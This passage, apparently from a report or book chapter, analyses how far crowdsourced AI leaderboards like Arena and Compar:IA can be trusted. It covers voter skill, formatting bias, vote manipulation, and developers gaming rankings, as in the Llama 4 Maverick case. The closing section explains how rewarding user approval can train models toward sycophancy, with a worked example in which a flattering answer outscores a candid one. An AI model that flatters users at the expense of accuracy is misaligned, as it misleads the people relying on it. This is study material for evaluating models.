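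Arena, formerly LMArena, changed several rules. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. In September 2025, Arena added a "preliminary" label for models it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough votes from after its release, though the policy doesn't give a number. Arena had originally proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, which would have applied only to developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel.

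Sampling changed more slowly. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) still showed models more often if their scores were high or uncertain. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described models as typically having an equal chance of appearing, with some increases for new and leading models.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private variants, a public count of how many each developer had tested, and permanent publication of every score. The October 2026 policy contains none of these. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test and Arena will publish the score. But developers of unreleased models still see the results privately and can withdraw. The policy also says that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data, which sounds narrower than the promise of July 2025, although the policy maintains that anyone can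 audit the leaderboard from public data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also enter a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a different version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place on Arena. Users who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below the Arena version.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies.

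The experimental version's score probably did reflect voters' opinions of it, so more votes would not have exposed the problem. Part of its appeal came from style, since its rank fell when Arena adjusted for emoji and positive tone. The error was to apply the score to the model people could download. A reader could have found the error only by comparing the name on the leaderboard with the released model's name, or by trying both models.

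Arena later adopted rules for this case. Since at least April 2026, it has required any developer that wants an early leaderboard place for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it would detect a difference, so the rule depends partly on developers' honesty and partly on users noticing.

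Smaller differences can remain even when the underlying model is the same. The April 2026 policy let a developer choose its Arena model's system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before the user's question. A developer could write these instructions to appeal to Arena's voters. The October version of the policy no longer includes the sentence allowing developers to choose the prompt.

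### Votes cast to move the ranking

Some people may vote for a particular model regardless of the quality of its answers. Huang and colleagues describe two studies of this risk. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Another team showed that, although Arena hides the models' names, an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer and can then consistently vote for or against a chosen model.

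A few hundred false votes can be enough to change a model's rank because its score depends on its own battles, not the site's total. If a model has won half of its 3,000 votes, adding 300 false wins raises its win rate to 54.5% and its score by about 32 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. The same 300 votes would have far less effect on a model with 100,000. New models are the easiest to manipulate because they have few votes, and they also attract the most publicity.

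The usual defences are to make voters log in, limit how many votes one person can cast and look for suspicious patterns. Arena has used automated bot checks and limited votes from each internet address. In September 2025 it added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it became more consistent in applying its filter for answers that reveal a model's identity. The January changes moved the rankings only slightly, which is mildly reassuring, though a filter can't show how many careful manipulators it missed.

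Targeted voting could be easier for developers than for ordinary users because, as Singh and colleagues note, Arena tells a developer when testing of its model begins and which codename the model has. They did not look for such voting, and found it hard to investigate because Arena removes suspicious votes before it publishes data, so outsiders have to rely on Arena to police it.

Loyal users can also bias the results without intending to cheat. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from some conversations that began as ordinary chats with a single model. Arena found that these votes favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, and it added a term to the score calculation to remove the effect.

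### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in April 2025, and now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, The Next Web (2026) reported that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. This figure extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

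The money comes from a service Arena introduced in September 2025, which gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users. In January 2026, investors valued the company at nearly $2 billion.

Arena is still independent of any single developer in the sense that matters most for an outside check, because its users cast the votes and no developer calculates the scores. But its customers include companies with a strong interest in the ranking, and Arena decides which models voters see, which votes to discard and how many private variants a developer may test. This doesn't show that any customer has bought a better place. Arena also has a commercial reason not to sell places. Developers cite its rankings because readers trust them, and readers would lose that trust if they learned that places were for sale.

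The more likely harm is that the paid service makes the leaderboard easier to optimise for. A developer that learns in detail which of its answers voters disliked can fix those answers before the next release, and its score may then rise faster than the model improves in general. This is harder to detect because Arena has no rival of similar size to compare its results with, since Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by crowdsourced votes, closed in March 2026.

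### Checks before trusting a place

- Compare the exact name on the leaderboard, including the date and any label such as "experimental" or "high", with the model that customers can use.
- See whether Arena still marks the score as preliminary. If it does, wait, because the score may include votes from the private test that selected the model.
- Ask the developer how many variants it tested. If it won't say, treat a lead of less than about 25 points as possible luck while the model has only a thousand or so votes.
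- Look at the ranking again a month later. Luck from private testing should fade as new votes arrive, but a real preference for the model's style will persist.
- Check whether the developer's announcement claims that voters preferred the model or that a research method worked. Even a fair first place is direct evidence only for the claim about voters.

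## What casual users can judge in a model's answer

A vote can only reflect what the voter noticed, even on a leaderboard that nobody manipulates. Arena's voters are unpaid, so they have little reason to spend long comparing two answers. In a minute, a voter can tell whether an answer addresses the question, is clear, has a suitable tone and leaves out anything obvious. Someone who asked for a web page or a game can also see whether it runs. But voters usually can't tell that quickly whether a date is right, whether a proof has a gap, whether the web page would expose its customers' passwords, or whether advice about a family quarrel will make it worse a month later.

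How well a voter can judge an answer also depends on who they are and what they ask. A nurse may quickly spot a wrong dose, and someone who asks a model to shorten their own email already knows the facts in it. Votes should therefore be much more reliable for some tasks than for others.

### Programs that voters can run

Software is the easiest kind of answer for casual users to judge, because many failures show on the screen. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a voting site where people compare two programs by running them. To check the votes, the researchers picked 470 of about 4,700 longer conversations at random and asked two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, to judge the same pairs. The programmers had to run every program and decide within ten minutes. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time.

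The original voters matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, which is the most anyone could expect from a casual vote. But people who visit a site for comparing code may well be programmers themselves. The experts also judged the programs by running them, so the agreement covers only what running a program reveals. Both groups could have missed that a program stores passwords without encryption, for example, because it looks the same on the screen as one that encrypts them.

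### Sums, facts and citations

In the 2025 Arena data, voters usually chose the correct answer to a math problem when the other answer was wrong. Jung and colleagues used an AI model to find 2,773 prompts in the data with a definite mathematical answer. That model and a second one then marked the responses, and the researchers kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two agreed. In 23% of these, exactly one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The mistakes included problems about discounts, taxes and square roots, which a voter could have checked with a calculator. In another 67%, both responses were correct, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those cases.

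If voters make mistakes at random, the better model still comes out ahead over many votes, but by less than it should. As an invented example, suppose that model A gets 60% of maths questions right and model B gets 50%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 30% of the questions and only B on 20%. On the other half, both are right or both are wrong, and voters split evenly. If voters always recognised the correct answer when only one model was right, A would get 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale. If they recognised it 74% of the time, A would get 52.4%, a lead of about 17 points.

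Voters' mistakes don't cancel out when they tend to favor the same model, no matter how many votes are collected. If B's answers look slightly more polished, and voters therefore choose B 55% of the time when correctness doesn't decide the vote, A's share falls to 49.9% and it loses its lead.

Citations offer a test of whether voters check facts. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web before answering. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control adds length, and found that voters preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, they also used AI models to compare each cited page with the claim it was cited for. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27, and citations that contradicted the claim had no clear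 effect. Most voters probably didn't open the links. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won partly for other reasons, such as being fuller.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who scored answers over three rounds missed factual errors. They treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable.

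Three experts re-judged 100 of the votes in Miroyan and colleagues' data and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With so few votes, the figure could easily be 9 points too high or too low, but it is well below the agreement on running code. Part of the gap may come from the experts, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it.

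Surge AI says it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells expert ratings of AI answers, so it benefits if people distrust casual ones. In one example, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117. In the other, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

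The examples are believable, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. If every judgement was a choice between two answers, 52% disagreement would mean that Arena's voters did slightly worse than chance, which fits badly with the 74% on maths and the 68% on web search. If ties counted as a third option, two people voting at random in the proportions of the 2025 data would disagree about 66% of the time, so 52% would mean that voters did better than chance.

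Surge AI also says that voters skim for two seconds before they click. *RSI Arena* measured something similar on a voting site that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. It counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 (77%) passed. Conference visitors are probably more patient than the general public, but the result makes it hard to believe that almost nobody reads the answers.

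### Advice that feels helpful

An answer can also do harm without containing a false statement. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to Reddit posts in which people complained about their lives or asked for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replied to each post three times, once with no instructions about its role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers focused on what they call endorsement, which is mainly agreement with the poster's account of why something happened or who was to blame. Across nearly 9,000 replies scored by AI models, Luna's replies as a friend contained more endorsement than its replies as a therapist and less often suggested another way of looking at the situation.

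Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults recruited online judged some of the same replies without knowing which role had produced each one. About three of the untrained adults rated each reply. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the reply's untrained raters noticed it in 18 of these, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). The untrained raters noticed comfort more often, 86% of the time.

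The untrained raters also found the roles about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version with no role 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4. A leaderboard built on such ratings would barely separate a model that encourages people to reconsider a grievance from one that confirms it. The raters in this study had a list of behaviours to look for, which Arena voters don't have. Some users may also like being agreed with, which is a separate problem from failing to notice it.

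Thirty instances is a small number, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Endorsement can also be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether it harmed anyone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different comparison. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one paid online rater read it as validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. The chance of finding at least one such rater grows with the number of raters, so the 48% figure overstates how often a typical rater differed from the experts.

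### What bold text does to a vote

Layout is the first thing a voter sees, and voters may prefer one layout over another for reasons that have little to do with substance. The largest recent analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, a site like Arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied the 137,293 French-language votes in its July 2026 release that picked a winner. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the voter had seen before voting and counted features such as bold passages and headings. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

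They then added the difference between the two answers on each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula also includes a score for each of the 116 models, so the estimates account for some models being better than others. Each figure below is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer, which is roughly a typical difference between two answers.

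| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Blocks of code | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Between two equally strong models, 19% higher odds means winning 54% of the votes instead of 50%, and 11% higher odds means winning about 53%. The figure for bold shrinks from column to column because answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists, and the formula divides the higher odds among these features. So the 11% also depends on which features are included, and it can't be treated as the effect of adding bold to a finished answer.

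Variety of vocabulary was the strongest language feature, raising the odds by 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it in stretches of 50 words so that long answers would not automatically look repetitive. Voters can notice varied vocabulary only by reading, which suggests that many of them do read. But technical terms also raise the measure, so voters may be responding to more specific content.

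Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. When the analysis included only formatting, bold raised an answer's odds of winning by 30.1% if people voted after a single message and by 7.4% if they voted after two or more. When it also included length and language, those figures were 15.8% and 3.1%, while the figure for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7% in longer conversations. One explanation is that people who have seen how a model follows instructions and responds to corrections rely less on layout. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder problems or more patience, which could also explain the difference. About 89% of the votes came after a single message, so the ranking mostly reflects the conversations in which bold text mattered most.

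Voters may prefer answers with bold text because the formatting sways them whatever the answer says. But a model that understands a question better may also be better at choosing which words to emphasise, in which case bold text goes with quality and voters are right to prefer it. Both explanations predict the pattern in the votes, including that highly ranked models use more formatting, so the pattern doesn't prove that voters are biased.

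Some evidence suggests that voters like formatting because it is useful. Blocks of code raised an answer's odds of winning by 13.1% when the prompt asked for code and lowered them by 6.1% when it asked for a piece of writing, though Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with rough keyword rules they had not validated. They also cite a review by Schneider and colleagues (2018) of 103 studies of teaching materials, in which headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they had read. Well-chosen bold text may therefore make an answer better.

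Whether to adjust rankings for formatting matters because the adjustment can move a model a long way. Removing the estimated effect of formatting took Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and lifted GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The adjusted ranking is fairer if bold text is only decoration, but if bold text reflects clear thinking, the adjustment lowers the rank of models that give good answers. Capability benchmarks don't settle which is true, because the adjusted rankings matched them no better than the original ones did. A clean test would show voters the same answers with the formatting switched on or off at random. Until someone runs that test, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Doing well in both is stronger evidence that a model is good than doing well in only one.

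### Complaints that a model got worse

Voters can also change their minds about what counts as good enough. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes for unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

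Chen and colleagues looked for causes other than the voters:

- *Harder prompts.* On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month.
- *Companies quietly altering the models.* The rise was 1.41 points a month for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies offered as fixed. For models with published weights it was 2.12 points.
- *Changes to the website.* Between one change to the voting page and the next, the share rose by between 1.03 and 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely they divided the period.
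- *Different people voting.* Among voters who returned over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also arrived harsher. For each month later that someone first voted, their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers.

Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, based on the strength of the models on the site. The most likely explanation is that people raised their standards as AI in general improved. However, the data don't record which other AI systems the voters had used, and model quality rose so steadily that its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, which would make them better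 judges. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so a few "returning voters" may be different people, and the data end in August 2024.

Complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence that it has, though they are sometimes right. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. But if, to use invented figures, complaints appear 90% of the time after a real decline and 75% of the time when nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Complaints should then raise a 50% suspicion of a decline only to about 55%.

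Comparing a model with an unchanged reference model gives much better evidence than tracking its rejection rate alone. Rejections clearly rose for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company watching only its own model's rejection rate would have concluded that the model was declining. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change among pairs that did not include the model, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. Rising standards also hide progress, so a new model whose satisfaction ratings match its predecessor's from a year earlier may be much better.

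### The case for casual voters

People's standards change over time, so asking them to compare two answers is safer than asking them to rate one. A comparison doesn't depend on remembering what a good answer looked like last year. People may also find it easier to say which of two answers they would rather use than whether one deserves seven out of ten.

Casual voters also ask real questions. LMArena, which has an interest in the claim, argued that hidden model names, changing prompts and changing users reduce bias and reflect how people use AI. Part of that claim is easy to check. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, only 19.3% of prompts asked for a simple fact, while the rest asked for things like an analysis, a recommendation or a plan. An expert could not grade most of those with an answer key. The person who asked is often the only one who knows whether the recommendation suited their budget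 or the summary left out the part they needed.

Some prompts have no correct answer for an expert to defend. Jung and colleagues found 81 votes that picked a winner on disputed political or historical questions where one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference. In such cases, the result may depend mostly on who votes.

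Casual voters can detect some differences in factual quality too. Miroyan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search in the part of Arena meant for searching. Voters preferred its opponents, which could search, in 40% of 315 comparisons and preferred Gemini in 29%. The rest were ties. The researchers also compared the same model with and without search in the general part of Arena, hiding the citations so that voters could not reward them. Overall, voters had no clear preference, but they favoured the version with search on requests for facts. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to its precise figures, dates and names. Voters who like precise details may also reward a model that has invented them.

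## Comparing vote rankings with measured capability

Voters notice some differences in quality and miss others, so a ranking based on their votes should partly match one based on tests with right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues measured this match for the French votes on Compar:IA. They mainly compared the votes with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks without using any votes. They also used six individual benchmarks, and the table gives each test's rank correlation with the votes.

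| Test | Models compared | Correlation with votes | Approximate 95% range | After removing formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 38 | 0.717 | 0.52 to 0.84 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.741 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.24 to 0.90 | 0.655 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | −0.14 to 0.87 | 0.488 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | −0.08 to 0.75 | 0.277 |
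| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | −0.21 to 0.80 | 0.399 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | −0.33 to 0.82 | 0.345 |

Ten or twelve models are too few to show that votes correlate less with one test than with another, so the lower figures for programming may not mean that votes track knowledge better than coding skill. The ranges, calculated from each correlation and the number of models, all include 0.7.

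A correlation of 0.717 means, under standard assumptions, that votes and the ECI agree on which model ranks higher in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That is good agreement, but the models range from small, old ones to the newest large ones, which are easy to tell apart. If the leading models differed only a quarter as much on the ECI as all 38 do (an invented figure), with the same noise, the correlation among them would fall to about 0.26 and the two rankings would agree on about 58% of pairs. A higher place in the vote ranking would then be evidence of greater capability with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. So votes can separate good models from poor ones and still provide little evidence about which of the leaders is most capable.

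Removing the estimated effect of formatting lowered all seven correlations, though by amounts that could be due to chance. The seven results also overlap, because many models appear in several of them. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control moves furthest on Compar:IA's live site, because they have no matching ECI score.

### The leaders in November 2026

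Two of Anthropic's models show how little the votes can reveal near the top of the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an ECI score of 155.6, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 162.5. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model, a leader in November 2025, a score of 152 and the best model on the index 173. The 6.9-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is about a third of the 21-point gap between those two models.

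Arena's voters rate Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 almost equally. In the text ranking for 23 to 29 November, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points and Fable 5 has 1,504. Opus 4.6 has 84,109 votes and Fable 5 has 45,277, enough to narrow the intervals to 3 and 4 points either side. Fable 5's true lead is therefore unlikely to be more than about 6 points, equivalent to a 51% win rate against Opus 4.6. An earlier copy of the ranking from Arena also had them one point apart.

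Arena also puts other models in the wrong order. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led a prominent intelligence ranking for about a week in mid-2026, until Fable 5 overtook it. On Arena, Opus 4.8 is 30th with 1,482 points, so voters should prefer the older Opus 4.6 to it about 53% of the time. It was not in the top 30 on the previous week's list from IT之家.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most striking example of a model that ranks much higher on benchmarks than in user votes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models on a set of benchmarks, had it tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Yet on 18 November the model was not in the top fifteen on Arena's text leaderboard, which Arena describes as a ranking for "everyday chat". In a September copy of Arena's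 ranking without style control, OpenAI's best model was 26th, so Astra was 26th or lower. Among OpenAI's older models, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 95th in November, ahead of GPT-5.2 (104th) and GPT-5 (108th).

Arena also runs a leaderboard for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that people see and use. In late November, first and thirtieth place were 185 points apart on this leaderboard, compared with 45 on the text leaderboard. At those gaps, the first-placed model should beat the thirtieth about 74% of the time on front-end work and about 56% of the time in chat.

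The front-end votes also show more progress than the text votes. The top text score rose from 1,491 in early December 2025, according to Arena, to 1,527 in late November 2026. If Arena kept its scale fixed, the 2026 leader would beat the 2025 leader about 55% of the time. Over almost the same period, the top front-end score rose from 1,518, in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), to 1,822, which implies a win rate of about 85%.

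Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,567 for front-end work on 5 June (Arena, 2026), and Fable 5 scored 1,654 two weeks later (Arena, 2026), a gap of 87 points. In November, the gap between them on text was 3 points. The June gap is provisional because Arena later recalculated Fable 5's coding score using only votes from July onwards.

### Why the text scores bunch together

The simplest explanation is saturation: most models answer typical prompts so well that voters can't tell which answer is better. Suppose voters see no real difference on 84% of prompts and choose at random, but pick the better model 90% of the time on the other 16%. The better model would then win 56% of votes, which is the rate predicted for the first-placed model against the thirtieth. The 2025 maths prompts give some support, since both answers were correct on two-thirds of them. Voters can still recognise a weak model. IBM's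 small Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305 points on 18 November, low enough to lose to the leader about 78% of the time.

But saturation should produce ties, so it doesn't explain why voters prefer Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 or ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5. Style is a more plausible explanation. When a large gain in capability adds only a few points, a small difference in tone or length can change the order.

Style control does not cause the bunching. In the September ranking without it, first and thirtieth place were 41 points apart, nearly the same as in the adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting doesn't make the order match measured capability either. On Compar:IA's live site in July, switching style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro both without the adjustment (5th and 15th) and with it (12th and 27th), although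 its ECI score is 140 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 155. Voters' preference for the older model therefore isn't explained by the amount of bold text or the length of the answers.

The two leaderboards may also attract different voters. People who ask for a web app are probably more likely to be programmers, and they may judge more strictly. Nationality and language seem to matter less. Compar:IA's ranking correlates at 0.792 with Arena's overall text ranking and at 0.779 with its ranking for French prompts, so French voters broadly agree with everyone else. But that comparison doesn't separate programmers from other people, so it wouldn't reveal a difference in expertise.

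The voting procedure probably explains much of the contrast. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* says that people use both apps before they vote. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* adds that voters also see apps that contain errors, so a broken app can lose at once, whereas a mistake in a written answer can go unnoticed. An experiment could test this explanation by showing the same voters the same programs, first as code and then running.

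Wide gaps between scores show that voters see a difference, but not that they are rewarding capability. On a web page, for example, they may be responding to the colours.

Some of the disagreement may also come from flaws in the tests. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. They also criticize benchmarks, citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because these were in their training data.

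Landgrebe and Smith's description fits the top of the text leaderboard fairly well. It fits the whole range less well, because persuasiveness unrelated to ability would not produce a correlation of 0.7 with the ECI. Where votes and benchmarks disagree, the votes are sometimes the better measure. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2025 that the top models in Copilot Arena, its voting system for programmers, differed from the top models on tests built from simple coding exercises. Copilot Arena's top models matched the ones that developers in online communities said they liked to use.

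### How Arena tries to restore sensitivity

If everyday prompts are too easy, one remedy is to rank models on harder ones. Arena uses the same kind of vote to publish separate rankings for hard prompts, expert-level prompts and particular occupations. These should help because harder prompts leave more room for a better answer, and people who ask expert questions may be able to judge the replies.

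In December 2025, 28 points separated first and ninth place in one of Arena's occupational rankings, compared with 43 on its overall text leaderboard. The occupational ranking used fewer than a third as many votes, so its scores were less certain, but the comparison provides no evidence that specialised prompts widen the gaps between leading models.

Arena also changed the mix of prompts in the main ranking in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats. It turns 10% of those chats into comparisons between two random models. According to Arena, these prompts are longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Voters in these chats also tended to favour the answer on the left, which Arena corrects for when it calculates scores. Six months later, scores at the top of the text leaderboard were still close, with 25 points between first and ninth place. This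 doesn't prove that the change failed, because the leading companies may have become closer in quality.

Arena's agent leaderboard, live since 4 June, drops the vote between two answers altogether. It ranks models on longer jobs in which they run commands, write files and search the web. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. For each session, it picks the main model at random, so a difference in results between models can't come from which users chose which model. As Arena explained at launch, it then measures five signals:

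- *Confirmed success.* The user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for the task.
- *Praise against complaint.* Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
- *Steerability.* Whether the model fixes a mistake after the user points it out.
- *Recovery from errors.* How many further commands the model needs after one fails through its own fault.
- *Invented tools.* Whether the model tries to use a tool that does not exist.

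For each signal, Arena compares the model's average result with the average across all the models, then averages the five differences:

$$\text{net improvement}_m = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E[Y_s \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}E[Y_s \mid k]\right)$$

Here $Y_s$ is the result on signal $s$, $m$ is the model and $M$ is the number of models. Arena gives recent sessions more weight because new models and new kinds of task keep appearing. A positive figure means the model does better than a typical one on the leaderboard.

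The last two signals come from the computer the model is working on, so the model can't improve them by being pleasant. The other three depend on users. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.44%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.12%. If Arena still averages the five signals equally, praise alone accounts for half of Fable 5.2's figure and two-thirds of its lead over Opus 5.5.

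Arena's rankings depend on its scoring rules as well as its data. Until 30 September, the steerability signal gave credit for fixing mistakes but none for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Until 12 October, the error signal ignored sessions without errors, so a model that never failed got no credit. Arena corrected both, and many models changed rank when it changed the error signal. On 18 November it announced another update to its method. A model's rank can therefore change between two months because of new scoring rules, even if no model has changed.

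The late-November rankings put the same models in quite different places:

| Model | Text | Front-end coding | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 4th | 4th |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4th | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1st | 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra | not in top fifteen | 6th | 6th |

Some models ran at different effort settings on different leaderboards. The effort setting changes how long a model reasons before answering, so it may account for part of the difference. Astra's place on the text leaderboard is from 18 November.

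### What a first place supports

First place on the text leaderboard is evidence that Arena's voters like a model's answers to everyday questions and writing requests at least as much as any rival's. Buyers can also use the narrow gaps between models to judge whether a higher-ranked one is worth its price. On 18 November, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about one cent for a typical task, compared with five cents for Carbon. With that gap, voters should prefer Carbon about 57% of the time, and many buyers would not pay five times as much for that.

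For web pages and small apps, first place on the front-end leaderboard is better evidence of skill, because people have used the result. The ranking still doesn't measure security or how easy the code is to maintain. In late November, the top two models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, were only 2 points apart, with intervals of ±15 and ±11 points, so the evidence supports only calling each of them one of the best two.

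The agent leaderboard is the most relevant of the three for long jobs with files and tools, and Fable 5.2's lead there is larger than the margins of error. That lead supports the claim that its users are more satisfied and that it makes fewer technical errors. A separate check is needed to tell whether the finished work is correct.

For hard mathematics, science or research, none of these rankings can replace a test with right answers. A poor ranking may also be weak evidence that a model lacks ability in these areas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a real advance in mathematics misses the top fifteen on the text leaderboard 80% of the time, and a model without one misses it 90% of the time. Astra's absence from the top fifteen would then lower a 50% belief in its mathematical advance only to about 47%.

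## Checking whether a model was trained to please

Users may prefer a new model because its developer trained it on users' approval. Their votes are then weaker evidence of progress, because the model was trained to win that kind of vote. Such training can also produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### How approval becomes a reward signal

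OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

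OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but a simple version would multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results:

$$R = w_{\text{main}}\, r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{approval}}\, r_{\text{approval}}$$

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model for its opinion of a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total, weights 80% and 20% | Total, weights 60% and 40% |
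|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training makes the candid answer more likely with the first set of weights and the flattering answer more likely with the second. The switch happens once approval has more than a third of the weight, even though both signals still score the answers as before.

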